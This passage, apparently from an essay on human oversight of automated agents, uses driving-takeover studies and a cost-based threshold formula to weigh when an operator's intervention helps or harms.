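Experiments may make people look better prepared to intervene than they are. In the driving simulator described in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers do a memory task while the car drives itself, and must take over when they are 7 seconds from a crash scene. Each participant does this nine times, always within a minute of the car taking control. The exact moment varies so that participants can't predict it, but they still know a request is coming, unlike an operator whose agent fails once a month.

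### When a takeover makes things worse

Some critics of human oversight argue that a late or badly informed takeover can be worse than none. The person has to work out what is happening while the situation gets worse and may disrupt an agent that would have recovered. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* traces part of this concern to the 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* and argues that automation often erodes a person's ability to catch what the machine misses.

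The decision rule can include this danger. Let *h* be the chance that an intervention causes a failure in a run that would have succeeded. The rule becomes:

intervene if *p* > (*C*/*L* + *h*) / (*e* + *h*)

In the delivery example, *C*/*L* is 0.05 and *e* is 0.5, so the threshold is 10% when *h* is zero. It rises to 25% if the operator ruins one good run in ten, and to about 44% if they ruin three in ten. At a base rate of 5%, an alarm means a 32% risk of failure, so an operator who ruins one good run in ten should respond to it, but one who ruins three in ten should leave the agent alone.

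Recordings from real roads show that the moments after a takeover can be dangerous. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

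This is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems. The drivers probably took over because the situation was already getting worse, and the recordings can't show what the system would have done if they hadn't. Some of the decline is also unavoidable. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. The time to collision is 3 seconds, and it keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough to reduce the closing speed by more than 10² / 30, or about 3.3 metres per second every second. Even a good driver needs a moment to brake that hard.

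The findings suggest that the danger can continue after a person takes control. Wang and Zhou estimate that it took a median of about 2.1 seconds for the gap to stop closing or the time to collision to return to its earlier level, and about a quarter of cases had not reached that point after five seconds. They recommend that the car keep assessing the danger after the driver takes over. A system could then add braking if the driver's braking isn't enough, which would lower the risk from a slow response while leaving the decision to the driver.

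Another option is to let a program make urgent decisions. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites a study that found that automation may be better at handling failures when time is critical, and that people should take over in most other cases. A robot arm could stop as soon as the alarm sounds and let a person decide what to do next. This removes the time pressure, but only where stopping is safe. A racing drone would fall if it switched off its motors, and a car that brakes sharply for every false alarm may cause an accident.

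If stopping isn't safe, the backup controller has to work in the conditions that caused the alarm. Engineers can't assume it will, because the specialists couldn't control a robot with a torso twice its normal weight. They should test each response in unfamiliar conditions as carefully as they test the agent.

Replaying failed runs from the moment of the alarm estimates only *e*. To estimate *h*, researchers also have to interrupt runs that would have succeeded and count how many the person spoils.
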